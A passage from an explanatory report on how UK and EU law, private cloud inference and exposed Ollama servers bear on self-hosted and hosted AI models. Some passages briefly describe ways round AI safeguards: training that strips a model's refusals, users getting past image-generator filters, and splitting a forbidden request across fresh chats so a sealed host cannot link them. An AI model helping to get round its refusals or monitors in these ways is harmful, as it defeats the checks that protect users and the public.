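Under the law, the tool is a "thing", which includes a program, electronic information or a service. Model weights are electronic information, so the offence can apply to weights stored on an offline laptop, even if the owner has never generated an image. An ordinary open-weight model should fall outside the offence, because the tool must be "made or adapted" to produce illegal images, and the possibility of misuse is not enough. Models adapted for legal pornography that also produce illegal images will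 be harder cases.

The act received royal assent on 29 April 2026, but on 28 July the government's legislation website still listed section 72 as "prospective" (not yet in force), with no start date. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says the offence will also apply in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

The act provides several defences, which the accused person has to prove:

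- Someone sent him the tool without his asking for it, and he did not keep it for an unreasonable time.
- He did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect.
- He was preventing, detecting or investigating crime, or acting for criminal proceedings.
- He was working for the intelligence services or for Ofcom, the communications regulator, as part of its online safety work.

Internet companies have separate protection. A company that stores a file for a user commits no offence if it did not know the file was such a tool and promptly removes it or blocks access once it knows. A site that distributes open-weight models could rely on this. As under the American reporting statute, the company has to act only when it knows, but here it must remove or block the file rather than report it.

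| What someone does with a self-hosted image model | United States, after *Anderegg* | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps an obscene virtual image of a child at home | Protected in the Seventh Circuit | Already a crime |
| Makes one | A crime under section 1466A, though Anderegg disputes that it can apply at home | Already a crime |
| Sends one to somebody else | A crime | Already a crime |
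| Keeps a model adapted to make them | No equivalent federal offence | A crime once section 72 takes effect |

It is unclear whether an American version of the British offence would survive a First Amendment challenge. A defendant could argue that if he may keep the images at home, the government cannot punish him for keeping software that makes them. Prosecutors could reply that a model, unlike a book or a film, can produce any number of images for other people. *Stanley* concerned the possession of films, so it does not settle whether the government can punish someone for possessing a tool that makes new images.

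The British offence would rarely apply to language models, because its definition of an abuse image does not include text. It might apply to a language model that someone had adapted to help an image generator, since the law also covers tools that "facilitate" the creation of images.

Section 72 doesn't require anyone to monitor private computers, so the police will need another way to find the tool. A message on a hosted platform could lead them to it, as one led American police to Anderegg. The same act lets customs officers at the border require a traveller to unlock a device if they reasonably suspect it contains child abuse material, and officers searching for images could find the model that made them.

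## European law and four people running the same model

Britain's new offence depends on why someone made or adapted a model, whereas European Union law depends more on how people use it. Under EU law, someone who downloads a model can therefore have no duties when using it at home but many when using the same file at work.

Suppose a company publishes an open-weight language model with 30 billion parameters under a free licence, and four people in the EU download it. A hobbyist chats with it at home. A law firm runs it on its own server for its staff. A start-up hosts it and sells access to the public. A developer trains it a little further and publishes her version for anyone to download, free of charge. Four laws might apply to them:

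- The AI Act sets rules for people who supply AI models and systems, and for people who use AI systems professionally.
- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the handling of information about identifiable people.
- The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers companies that transmit or store information for others.
- The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

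| | AI Act | GDPR | DSA | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | No duties | No duties while her use stays personal | Does not apply | Not liable, because she supplies nothing |
| Law firm | Support staff's understanding of AI; much more if it uses the model for a high-risk purpose | Full duties to clients, staff and others | Does not apply | Possibly the manufacturer of a tool it builds, but with little at stake |
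| Start-up | Tell users they are talking to AI; mark the output | Full duties to users | Disputed; may have to report threats to life | Liable as a manufacturer |
| Developer | Usually none for a small change | Duties if she trains on personal data; disputed for the weights themselves | Applies to the download site, not to her | Not liable if her version is open-source and non-commercial |

None of the listed rules requires anyone to search prompts for planned crimes. The start-up may have to report some of what it finds, depending on how courts classify chatbots under the DSA.

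### The AI Act: home, office and public service

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through a law called the digital omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the combined text. Under the act, a "provider" is a person or company that develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" is a person or company that uses an AI system under its own authority, except "in the course of a personal non-professional activity", so the hobbyist is not a deployer.

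This exclusion covers even some harmful uses. Since 2 December 2026 the act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. But the omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), applies the ban on using such systems to deployers. A man who uses a model on his own laptop to turn a neighbour's photograph into a realistic nude is not a deployer, so he appears not to break the AI Act, although he may well commit a crime under national law.

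The law firm is a deployer. It must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but since the omnibus it no longer has to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. It has few other duties under the act for everyday work such as summarising contracts.

The firm would have far more duties if the partners asked the model to rank job applicants, because recruitment is on the act's list of high-risk uses. It would probably also become the provider of a high-risk system, since it would have given a general tool a high-risk purpose. As a deployer, it would have to assign trained people to oversee the system, tell workers before using it on them, and report serious incidents. It would also have to keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise.

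The act also requires deployers of high-risk systems to "monitor" them, which means checking that the systems work properly, not looking for misuse by employees. The omnibus postponed all these high-risk duties. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices.

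It is less clear whether the firm is the provider of its everyday assistant. A company can put a system into service "for own use", so a firm that builds its own assistant and names it after itself seems to qualify. But the firm may only have connected a downloaded model to a ready-made chat program, and the act does not make clear whether that counts as developing a system.

The start-up is clearly the provider of an AI system. It must make sure users know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious, and it must label generated text with a mark that software can detect, as far as technically feasible. If it launched before 2 August 2026, it had until 2 December to add the mark. A self-hoster can often remove the mark, because the program that runs the model usually adds it as the model writes.

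These rules don't require the start-up to look for users who are planning violence. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) observe in *Regulating AI Agents* that the act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is much more demanding, but it is meant for the companies that develop the models.

The new ban on intimate images comes closest to linking duties to control. It applies to a provider whose system foreseeably produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards, even if the provider never intended them. The omnibus lists filters, refusal training and abuse detection among the possible safeguards, and suggests that providers who keep "effective control", for instance through a website, could also track and report misuse. If someone gets around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable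 for the way it released the system, such as an open-source release. A host that offers an image generator may therefore have to do more than a developer who only published the weights. The ban covers images, video, audio and similar material, so it would rarely apply to a text-only model.

### When does changing a model make someone its provider?

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The company that first published the 30-billion-parameter model is its provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer who changed it becomes a provider only if her change used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

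A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations in training as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which are the short pieces of text that a model processes. If the company trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, it used

6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁴ calculations,

and a third of that is 9 × 10²³. If the developer then trains the model on 100 million tokens of her own, she uses

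6 × 30 billion × 100 million ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ calculations,

or one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. Even if she did cross it, she would only have to document her own changes and the new training data.

Computing power is a poor measure of danger here. If the developer's training removed the model's refusals, her version could be much more dangerous than the original but still fall far below the threshold. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, though, and *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that whether a change is significant depends on the individual case. A court could therefore decide that removing the refusals matters more than the computing power used.

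The original company published the weights under a free licence, so it does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for businesses that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, which is why inno3's *Open Source and AI* calls the act's exclusion of open-source AI largely formal.

Many open-weight models may not qualify for the exemption. The act requires a licence that lets people freely use, modify and distribute the model, but Cooley points out that these models' licences often restrict commercial use or limit the number of users. Charging for commercial use also rules out the exemption, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Collecting personal data in return for access rules it out too, unless the data is used only for security.

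The exemption also does not apply to a model that poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training the example model took about a quarter of that. The developer of a systemic-risk model must test it against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks found, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The law firm and the start-up would not take on these duties by running such a model.

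The European Commission (2025) says in its guidelines that this assessment must continue throughout the model's life, including while people use it. That is harder for an open-weight model. A company that also hosts its model can study how people use it there, but for copies on private machines it has to rely on its own tests, published research and reports from others.

The omnibus also lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, order some companies to retain data it needs to check whether they comply. Such an order could apply to ChatGPT, because OpenAI makes both the model and the service. It would not ordinarily apply to the start-up, which runs someone else's model and therefore answers to national authorities.

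### The GDPR: what counts as a household

The GDPR does not apply when a person handles data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity", so the hobbyist can paste her sister's medical letter into her model without a legal basis or a privacy notice. A host that processed the same letter for her would not be exempt, because the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing.

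The EU's Court of Justice reads the exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer had put information about her colleagues on a web page, and the court held that publishing it to an unlimited number of people was not a household activity. In *Ryneš* (2014), it reached the same conclusion about a home security camera that also filmed the street. The hobbyist would therefore lose the exemption if she published what the model wrote about her neighbours, and probably if she let strangers use her machine. She would also lose it if she used the model for paid work, even at home.

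The law firm has no such exemption. It must have a legal basis for putting personal data into the model, keep the data secure and delete it when the firm no longer needs it. It must also answer people who ask for a copy of their data, subject to exceptions that protect legal secrets. If a breach puts people at risk, the firm has 72 hours from discovering it to notify the data protection authority. The maximum fine for the most serious violations is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

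Because the firm runs the model itself, it does not need a data processing contract with a host or have to justify sending client files to a company in the United States. But those files also contain information about opponents and witnesses. The GDPR does not require the firm to inform those people if professional secrecy forbids it, but the firm must still protect their data.

The firm also owes duties to its staff. Prompts show what employees are working on, what they don't understand and sometimes their problems at home. If the firm logs prompts, it must tell staff and have a good reason. It can rarely rely on their consent, because employees may not feel free to refuse. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, ruled for an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account. The national courts had not properly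 checked whether the employer had warned him about the monitoring or could have used a less intrusive method. A firm that wants to check for leaks of client data would be safer logging who used the model and when, and reading prompts only when it has a specific suspicion.

The start-up owes its users similar duties. If it serves businesses, it may be only a "processor", which handles data on a customer's instructions, while the customer carries most of the responsibility. If it scans prompts for misuse, it needs a legal basis and must keep the scanning proportionate.

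The GDPR does not prevent a company from calling the police. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the rules, treats reporting a possible crime or a threat to public security as a legitimate interest of the company. A European company in OpenAI's position in June 2025 could therefore have made a good case that privacy law did not require it to stay silent.

If the developer trains a model on her customers' emails, the GDPR applies to that training. It might also apply to the finished weights, because models sometimes repeat names and facts from their training data, but this is less clear. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model does not store personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the national authorities, took a different position that December. It said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous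 only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract that data from it.

The board's reading also affects the law firm and the start-up, which hold any personal data in the weights as soon as they download the file. The board expects companies that use a model to make appropriate checks on whether its developer trained it lawfully, which is hard to do for a file from a stranger. The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the wider omnibus package, but White & Case reported in the summer of 2026 that Parliament and the member states were still negotiating them.

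### The Digital Services Act: is a chatbot an intermediary?

Article 8 of the DSA forbids any general obligation on an "intermediary service" to monitor the information it transmits or stores, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. If the start-up is an intermediary, no EU country can make it scan every prompt for planned shootings.

Article 18 of the DSA also requires hosting services, including small companies, to promptly inform the police or judicial authorities when they become aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The crime need not have happened yet. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's test of an imminent and credible risk. If Article 18 had applied to the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, OpenAI would probably have had to report her once its staff had reviewed the chats and suspected a planned attack. Canada's Bill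 C-34 would let the company decide whether to report.

Both articles apply to a chatbot only if it is an intermediary. The DSA was drafted with other services in mind, and it defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (Hacker, Engel and Mauer, 2023) argues that chatbots fall outside this definition because users request the text but the model produces it. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (Kuenzler and Schmid, 2025) applies the DSA to language models when a company builds them into a platform or search engine that the act already covers.

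The 2026 omnibus suggests a broader reading. It gives the AI Office authority over AI systems that "constitute" a very large online platform or search engine, as well as over systems built into one. Parliament and the member states evidently thought that a chatbot could itself be such a service. The wording does not settle the matter for the start-up, because very large services have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and a chatbot that never searches the web is hard to describe as a search engine.

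A better argument for the start-up's case separates the user's prompts from the model's answers. If the start-up saves a user's chat history, it stores her prompts at her request, much as a cloud storage company stores her documents. On that reading, the start-up hosts the prompts and must report a threat it notices in them, but it cannot claim a host's protection from liability for the model's answers. A company could reply that storage is only incidental to answering questions. If it deleted each prompt after answering, it would have a much stronger case that it is not a host.

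If courts decide that chatbots are not intermediaries, the start-up is not bound by Article 18 but also loses the protection of Article 8. A country could then try to pass a law requiring scanning, but the law would still have to respect the rights to privacy and data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

The law firm's server is only for its own staff, and the hobbyist serves nobody, so the DSA covers neither. The download site where the developer uploads her version is a hosting service, so it must provide a way to report illegal files. It risks losing its protection from liability if it knows a file is illegal and leaves it up, but no country can order it to inspect every model people upload.

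### The Product Liability Directive: who pays for a defect

The 1985 directive did not mention software. The new one counts software as a product, whether people download it or use it over a network. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. She can claim for death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. She can also claim for damage to property, unless she used it only for work, and for the loss or corruption of data that she did not use for work.

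The start-up is the manufacturer of its chatbot, even though it did not train the model. If a defect in the free model harms a user, the start-up is liable, as it would be for any other faulty component. It also remains responsible for defects that appear later while it still controls the product, including those it could have fixed with a safety update.

It is unclear when a harmful answer counts as a defect. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Under the new directive, information is also not a product. A host could argue that its chatbot, too, only gives information. An injured user could reply that a newspaper prints an author's advice, whereas the software itself produced this answer,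 so the fault lies in how the product works. The user's argument seems better, but no court has tested it under the new directive.

The directive gives companies a reason to keep records. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless it proves otherwise. The directive is unclear about what happens if the start-up has no evidence to disclose because it routinely deletes chats. Zero retention protects users' privacy but may leave an injured user without proof, unless she saved the conversation herself.

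The developer is outside the directive as long as her version is free and open-source and she supplies it outside any commercial activity. Sharing it on a public download site does not count as commercial activity. If she charged for it, or took personal data in exchange and used it for anything other than improving security or compatibility, she could become liable. A large company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid cloud service is a harder case, because the weights are free but their release serves its business. Courts will have to decide which matters more.

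The law firm could count as a manufacturer too, because the definition includes someone who develops a product for their own use. This should rarely matter, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss. If the model invents a court ruling and a client loses money, the client would sue the firm for poor legal work under national law.

The hobbyist supplies nothing, so she owes no compensation under the directive. But if the developer's free version harms her, she probably cannot claim from the developer under the directive. She could try claiming from the original company if its release was commercial and the defect was in the model before the developer changed it.

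## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and other hosts that cannot read prompts

Under Article 18 of the DSA, a hosting service has to report a threat to life only once it becomes aware of one. Several companies now run models on servers they have built so that nobody at the company can read the prompts. This technique, called private inference, offers much of the privacy of running a model on a laptop, with a far larger model than a laptop can run. A host that uses it may never learn the facts that would trigger a duty to report.

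Apple has published one of the most detailed accounts of a system designed so that the host cannot read prompts. It introduced the system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for requests too demanding for the model on an iPhone, iPad or Mac.

### How a prompt travels through Apple's system

End-to-end encryption, in which only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message, works for messaging because the server only passes messages on, but a model needs readable text. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* therefore describes a server that decrypts the prompt but gives Apple's staff no way to see it. Suppose the woman with the doctor's letter asks her iPhone to explain the letter, and the phone needs the larger model on the server.

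1. The phone asks for available servers through a relay, run by another company, which hides her internet address from Apple. It presents a single-use token that proves the request is legitimate. Apple signs these tokens without seeing their serial numbers, so it can recognise its signature later but can't tell whose token it was.
2. Each server offers an attestation, which is a signed statement of the software it is running. The statement includes a fingerprint of the software, a number computed from the code that changes if anyone alters the code.
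3. The phone looks for that fingerprint in a public log of Apple's releases. Apple can add entries to the log but can't remove one without leaving evidence. If the fingerprint isn't there, the phone sends nothing.
4. The phone encrypts the letter so that only the servers that passed the check can decrypt it. The equipment that directs traffic inside the data centre cannot.
5. A server decrypts the letter, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes both. It has no remote login for administrators and no general-purpose logging. At each restart it makes new random keys for its storage, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

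Apple also publishes the programs recorded in the log, supplies tools for running them on a Mac, and pays researchers who find flaws. A researcher can compute the fingerprint of a published program and check that it matches the one in the log. Under an ordinary zero-retention contract, by contrast, the customer has to trust the host to delete the prompts.

Because the relay and the tokens hide who sent a request, Apple's equipment also can't steer one person's requests to a particular machine. Someone who took over a single server would get a small, random share of everyone's prompts. If police brought Apple an order for this woman's conversations, Apple would have no stored copies to give them, and tampering with one server would not reliably capture her next conversation.

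### What she still has to trust

A user has to trust Apple's hardware and the software on her own phone, which checks the attestation. Apple decides which programs the servers may run. It could release a version that copied prompts, and although the log would permanently record that version, somebody would have to examine it to notice the copying. Apple promised to publish each program within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if the related software updates came out first. A phone may therefore rely on a program that outsiders haven't yet been able to study. Apple releases only part of the source code, so outsiders have to analyse the rest in compiled form, which is slower.

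A carefully designed system can still have flaws. A researcher at the security company Sentry received $150,000 for finding one in Private Cloud Compute, according to the company's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). Apple had opened that system to inspection, but most hosts' servers get no such scrutiny.

In June 2026 Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, with Nvidia and Intel chips, to run models it had built with Google's Gemini technology. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the core requirements are unchanged and that Apple still controls the software. But users now depend on more companies, so Apple keeps a ledger of the machines and, for parts that could leak data, bases the attestation on at least two independent vendors. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during that summer's preview.

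### WhatsApp, Google and Confer

Meta uses a similar design for WhatsApp's message summaries and writing suggestions. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes servers with trusted execution environments, which are sealed parts of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. According to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* (2026), Meta announced in May 2026 that over the following months it would release Incognito Chat, a chatbot mode that uses the same system and saves no conversations. Cross-Border Data Forum's *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) calls this the biggest structural change in consumer chatbot privacy in two years.

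Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025. It supports Pixel phone features such as Magic Cue, which offers timely suggestions, and summaries of voice recordings. Confer, a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, creator of the encrypted messenger Signal, runs models in trusted execution environments and encrypts saved chats with keys that stay on the user's devices. Muffett's *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta* quotes Marlinspike's plan to build Confer's technology into Meta AI while keeping Confer independent. Marlinspike was still running Confer in late November, according to Constantin's *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (2026).

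| Service | What people use it for | What checks the server's software | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple's AI features | The user's device, against a public log | The programs and some source code |
| WhatsApp's Private Processing | Summaries, writing help, Incognito Chat | The user's device, against a log that Cloudflare keeps | The programs, if Meta accepts the researcher; not the models or their standing instructions |
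| Google's Private AI Compute | Some Pixel features | Mainly Google's own central system | At launch, fingerprints of the programs and a summary of an outside audit |
| Confer | A general chatbot | The user's device, against a public log | The server software |

Google hired the security firm NCC Group, whose consultants spent 100 working days reviewing Private AI Compute. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) concluded that the system gives users strong protection from a rogue employee. But they also found that Google "as a whole organization" could still expose data, because its central system could approve an altered server. In *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google promised that outside experts would later be able to inspect the attestations.

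WhatsApp's main privacy gap is web search. When a prompt requires current information, the model sends a search query out of the sealed environment as readable text. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity to queries, lets users turn searching off, and limits each prompt to five queries of up to 100 characters, which is still long enough to include a name and a diagnosis.

Smaller hosts may promise more than their attestations prove. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar (2026) checked a service that passes prompts on to the AI company Venice, among others. The service's attestation could not rule out that an administrator could log in to the sealed environment, and it did not cover the model or the software that ran it. Bednar still considered the attestation useful evidence, but for a narrower claim than "private inference" suggests.

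Private inference also doesn't ensure that everyone in a conversation has agreed to involve an AI. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) argue in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that private inference doesn't resolve the conflict between AI and secure messaging. One member of a group chat can ask for a summary of what the others wrote. WhatsApp has a setting that blocks this, and Signal has begun to stop Apple's and Google's assistants from reading its chats, according to Cluley (2026) in *Signal blocks AI assistants from snooping on your encrypted messages*.

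### Why hosts don't compute on encrypted text

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the server with readable text, because the server would calculate on encrypted numbers. A toy example shows the idea. To encrypt a number, cube it, divide by 33 and keep the remainder. Then 2 becomes 8, and 4 becomes 31. A server that has only 8 and 31 can multiply them to get 248, whose remainder is 17. And 17 is the encrypted form of 8, since

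8³ = 512 = (15 × 33) + 17.

The user decrypts 17 and gets 8, the product of 2 and 4, though the server never saw any of those numbers in readable form. (Anyone could break a scheme this small.)

A language model needs billions of additions as well as multiplications. The schemes that allow both add random noise to each encrypted number, and the noise grows with every step until the server has to reduce it, which takes a lot of computation. *Cachemir* (2026), one of the faster systems, needed up to 100 seconds on a graphics processor to produce a single token with Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. At 100 seconds a token, a 300-token answer would take more than eight hours. The same model can write it in seconds without encryption, and hosted models are often many times larger.

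Anderson and colleagues also considered splitting the work among several companies so that none sees the whole prompt. They judged this infeasible too, because running a modern model takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks these methods can handle. For now, a practical private service therefore has to decrypt the prompt somewhere.

### What can still leak

Encryption hides the words in a conversation but not necessarily how much data passes or when. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers trained software to recognise a sensitive topic from the size and timing of encrypted chatbot traffic. They simulated an observer looking for one such conversation among 10,000 others. For 17 of the 28 models tested, the software could find between 5% and 50% of the target conversations with no false alarms. An internet provider or a government could watch traffic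 this way. Several hosts have since added random filler to their answers. The researchers studied ordinary hosts, but preventing a host from reading prompts would not by itself change what an observer sees on the network.

Physical attacks threaten the sealed environment. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from servers with Intel and AMD protections. An attacker with such keys could make an unsafe server pass as a sealed one. The attack requires physical access to the server, which most criminals lack but the company that owns it has.

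Meta lists physical attacks among the risks it tries to reduce, and acknowledges that its graphics processors do not encrypt their main memory. Meta does not try to defend against an attacker who colludes with its hardware suppliers. Apple says it does not rely on the chipmakers' protections alone. Private inference therefore protects better against a curious employee or a remote hacker than against a host determined to cheat its users.

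### Monitoring without reading

A host that cannot read prompts keeps some control that the publisher of an open-weight model gives up. It can replace a faulty model for everyone at once, and users can't remove the safeguards. But it loses the ability to notice that a particular user is dangerous.

| Measure | What the host learns | Could it identify the person to the police? |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | Nothing, or an anonymous total | No |
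| A classifier inside the sealed environment interrupts | Nothing, or an anonymous total | No, unless the host builds a way for alerts to leave |
| Limits on each account or device | How often somebody asks for access | Yes, but without evidence of what the person wrote |
| A report from a user or relative | Whatever the report contains | Often |

Refusal training works the same way on a sealed server as on an ordinary one. The host can test refusals before release, but it can't read later conversations to see where they failed.

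A classifier can also run next to the model. Anderson and colleagues describe how Google's "AI Safety Modules" check answers against its policies inside sealed environments. Meta goes further and tries to stop its staff from inferring a classifier's result from the amount of data moving between machines. In both systems, the software can respond to a dangerous message without informing anyone, for example by blocking the answer or showing a crisis line. Google can also collect anonymous statistics from its sealed servers. A host could count crisis referrals the same way, which California will require operators to report.

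Usage limits reveal less than on an ordinary host. Google has a separate server check the device, enforce the limits and issue an anonymous token, so Google can see that a device requests an unusual number of tokens but not how it uses them. Google could refuse tokens to someone it already knew to be dangerous, but it couldn't use prompts to identify such a person.

A host that keeps no prompts also cannot detect misuse spread across separate chats. WhatsApp's server stores nothing between requests, so the phone has to resend the earlier conversation each time. If someone tries many versions of a forbidden request, each in a new chat, the server cannot tell that they came from the same person. Anthropic keeps prompts sent to its most capable models in order to detect such patterns.

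User reports are valuable in messaging because the person who receives a threat can forward it. WhatsApp couldn't read messages, but it said it made more than 400,000 reports to NCMEC in 2020, relying on users' reports and on unencrypted material such as profile photos. A chatbot conversation usually has only one human in it, who is unlikely to report himself, though a relative who sees the screen might report him.

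If ChatGPT had worked this way in 2025, its software could still have refused Van Rootselaar's requests or interrupted her. But OpenAI's staff would have learned no more about her plans than if she had run a model at home.

### Which legal duties survive

Duties that depend on knowledge, such as those in 18 U.S.C. 2258A and Article 18 of the DSA, may never arise for a host that cannot read prompts. A lawsuit modelled on *Tarasoff* would face the same obstacle, unless a court decided that the host should have known. Whether a company deserves blame for choosing not to know is a separate moral question.

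A host can meet duties about how its product behaves without reading any prompts. Section 51 of Canada's Bill C-34 would require a chatbot to interrupt a user in crisis, which a classifier running inside a sealed service can do. The new Product Liability Directive applies regardless of what the maker knew. The families' claims about what ChatGPT wrote to the Tumbler Ridge shooter could also have gone ahead against a sealed service, although their lawyers would have struggled to prove what it wrote.

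Some evidence would remain. WhatsApp lets users record and export what Private Processing handled for them, along with the answers and attestations. The setting is off by default, so most people would not have turned it on before they needed the record. Even without a transcript, the logs might help because they contain fingerprints of the programs and models that Meta deployed. Meta archives each version before using it, so a court could order the company to produce the one that was running on a given day, and experts could test whether it encouraged self-harm. An ordinary host may have the conversation but no comparable public proof of which safety software was running at the time.

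### Should the law require a way in?

Some governments will find it hard to accept hosts that cannot read prompts. Muffett predicts a "safety regulatory meltdown" over Marlinspike's work with Meta. Lawmakers could require hosts to be able to read a suspect's conversations under a court order, or to have the sealed software alert the company or the police. Governments have tried to get both from encrypted messaging and storage services.

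In 2021, Apple itself designed an alert system in which iPhones would compare photos with fingerprints of known child abuse images before uploading them to Apple's cloud. After about 30 matches, Apple's staff could have seen the matching photos and reported the user to NCMEC. Apple estimated that the system would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion each year. Security researchers and civil-liberties groups objected that a government could demand that Apple add other images, such as political posters, and that users couldn't check what was on the list. Apple postponed the plan within weeks and dropped it in December 2022. It later said that scanning private photos could give data thieves new openings and lead to wider surveillance.

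A chatbot alert system would be less accurate than the one Apple abandoned. Apple's software looked for copies of known pictures, but nobody can compile a list of the conversations that precede a shooting. A classifier would have to classify new text, and in the earlier hypothetical example, more than nine in ten alerts were false even with the stricter classifier. If employees checked the alerts before the police saw them, the host would have to open the conversations of about 10,000 harmless people, and it would need a permanent mechanism for opening conversations.

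Access under a court order affects fewer people, because the police must already suspect somebody. It would not have helped in Tumbler Ridge unless the police had thought to ask about the shooter's chats. The host would also have to store conversations it now deletes, or be able to divert one person's future prompts, which Apple designed its system to prevent. Hackers and other governments would target any such mechanism. When Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, Apple responded in February 2025 by withdrawing its strongest encryption from British users. The police gained access to data mainly because Apple could once again read it.

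Supporters of access have a serious argument from the same history, which is that companies presumably now miss some abuse they used to find. NCMEC counted about 7 million fewer incidents in 2024 than in 2023 and attributed part of the drop to Meta's adoption of end-to-end encryption in Messenger. Supporters can add that a chatbot does more than carry messages, because the company's own model may be helping with the crime.

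That last point is a better reason to regulate the model than to let others read the conversations. A law could require sealed hosts to run crisis and violence safeguards, let inspectors test them, and publish anonymous totals of how often the safeguards are triggered. Some dangerous users would go undiscovered. But a general power to read prompts would expose every user of the service, while a careful criminal could switch to running an open-weight model at home. Canada may leave the choice to ministers, since senators declined to stop the government from using Bill C-22 to weaken encryption.

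## Exposed Ollama servers and the self-hoster who serves strangers

Researchers keep finding thousands of self-hosted models that anyone on the internet can use. Their owners may have less privacy than they think, and some are hosting models for strangers without knowing it. Without this exposure, running a model at home should be at least as private as using one of Apple's sealed servers, because no company handles the prompts.

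Many of these models run on Ollama, a free program that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on the owner's machine. Ollama's chief executive calls it the largest program of its kind in *I'm the cofounder of the world’s largest platform to run open models* (Morgan, 2026).

By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, so its lack of a login does no harm. But an owner who wants to reach the model from her phone or share it with colleagues may open it too widely and let strangers connect. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that strangers can then use her models, copy them and add new ones.

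### How many servers are open

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and the internet-scanning company Censys scanned for open Ollama servers for 293 days. They published the results in SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* in January 2026. They found 175,108 servers in 130 countries, though not all at the same time. More than a third appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the sightings.

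It is hard to tell how many of these servers were in people's homes. By one classification, 56% were on fixed telecom networks, which serve both homes and businesses. By another, 32% were on telecom and residential networks, and 32% were with the largest cloud companies.

Later research suggests that most open servers are rented cloud machines. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, checked for open servers daily for a year. They found 152,137 internet addresses, but only 16,059 were active on the last day, 13 February 2026. They could infer the network type for 43% of the addresses, of which 57% belonged to cloud and hosting companies and 22% to home broadband or other telecom connections. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) also describes mostly cloud machines, not hobbyists' computers.

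Other totals vary widely. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) estimates about 300,000 servers, while the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 on 10 November 2026, according to Cornelißen. Some counts cover a single day and others many months, and some include decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. Censys' earlier *Ollama Drama* found 10,600 servers that were probably genuine, but only 1,500 answered a test prompt. The single-day counts from 2026 suggest that roughly 8,000 to 16,000 servers are open at any one time.

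Exposed Ollama servers are part of a larger problem. In July 2026, Censys counted 267,915 addresses with exposed AI software of all kinds, up 63% in nine months, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*.

### What strangers can reach

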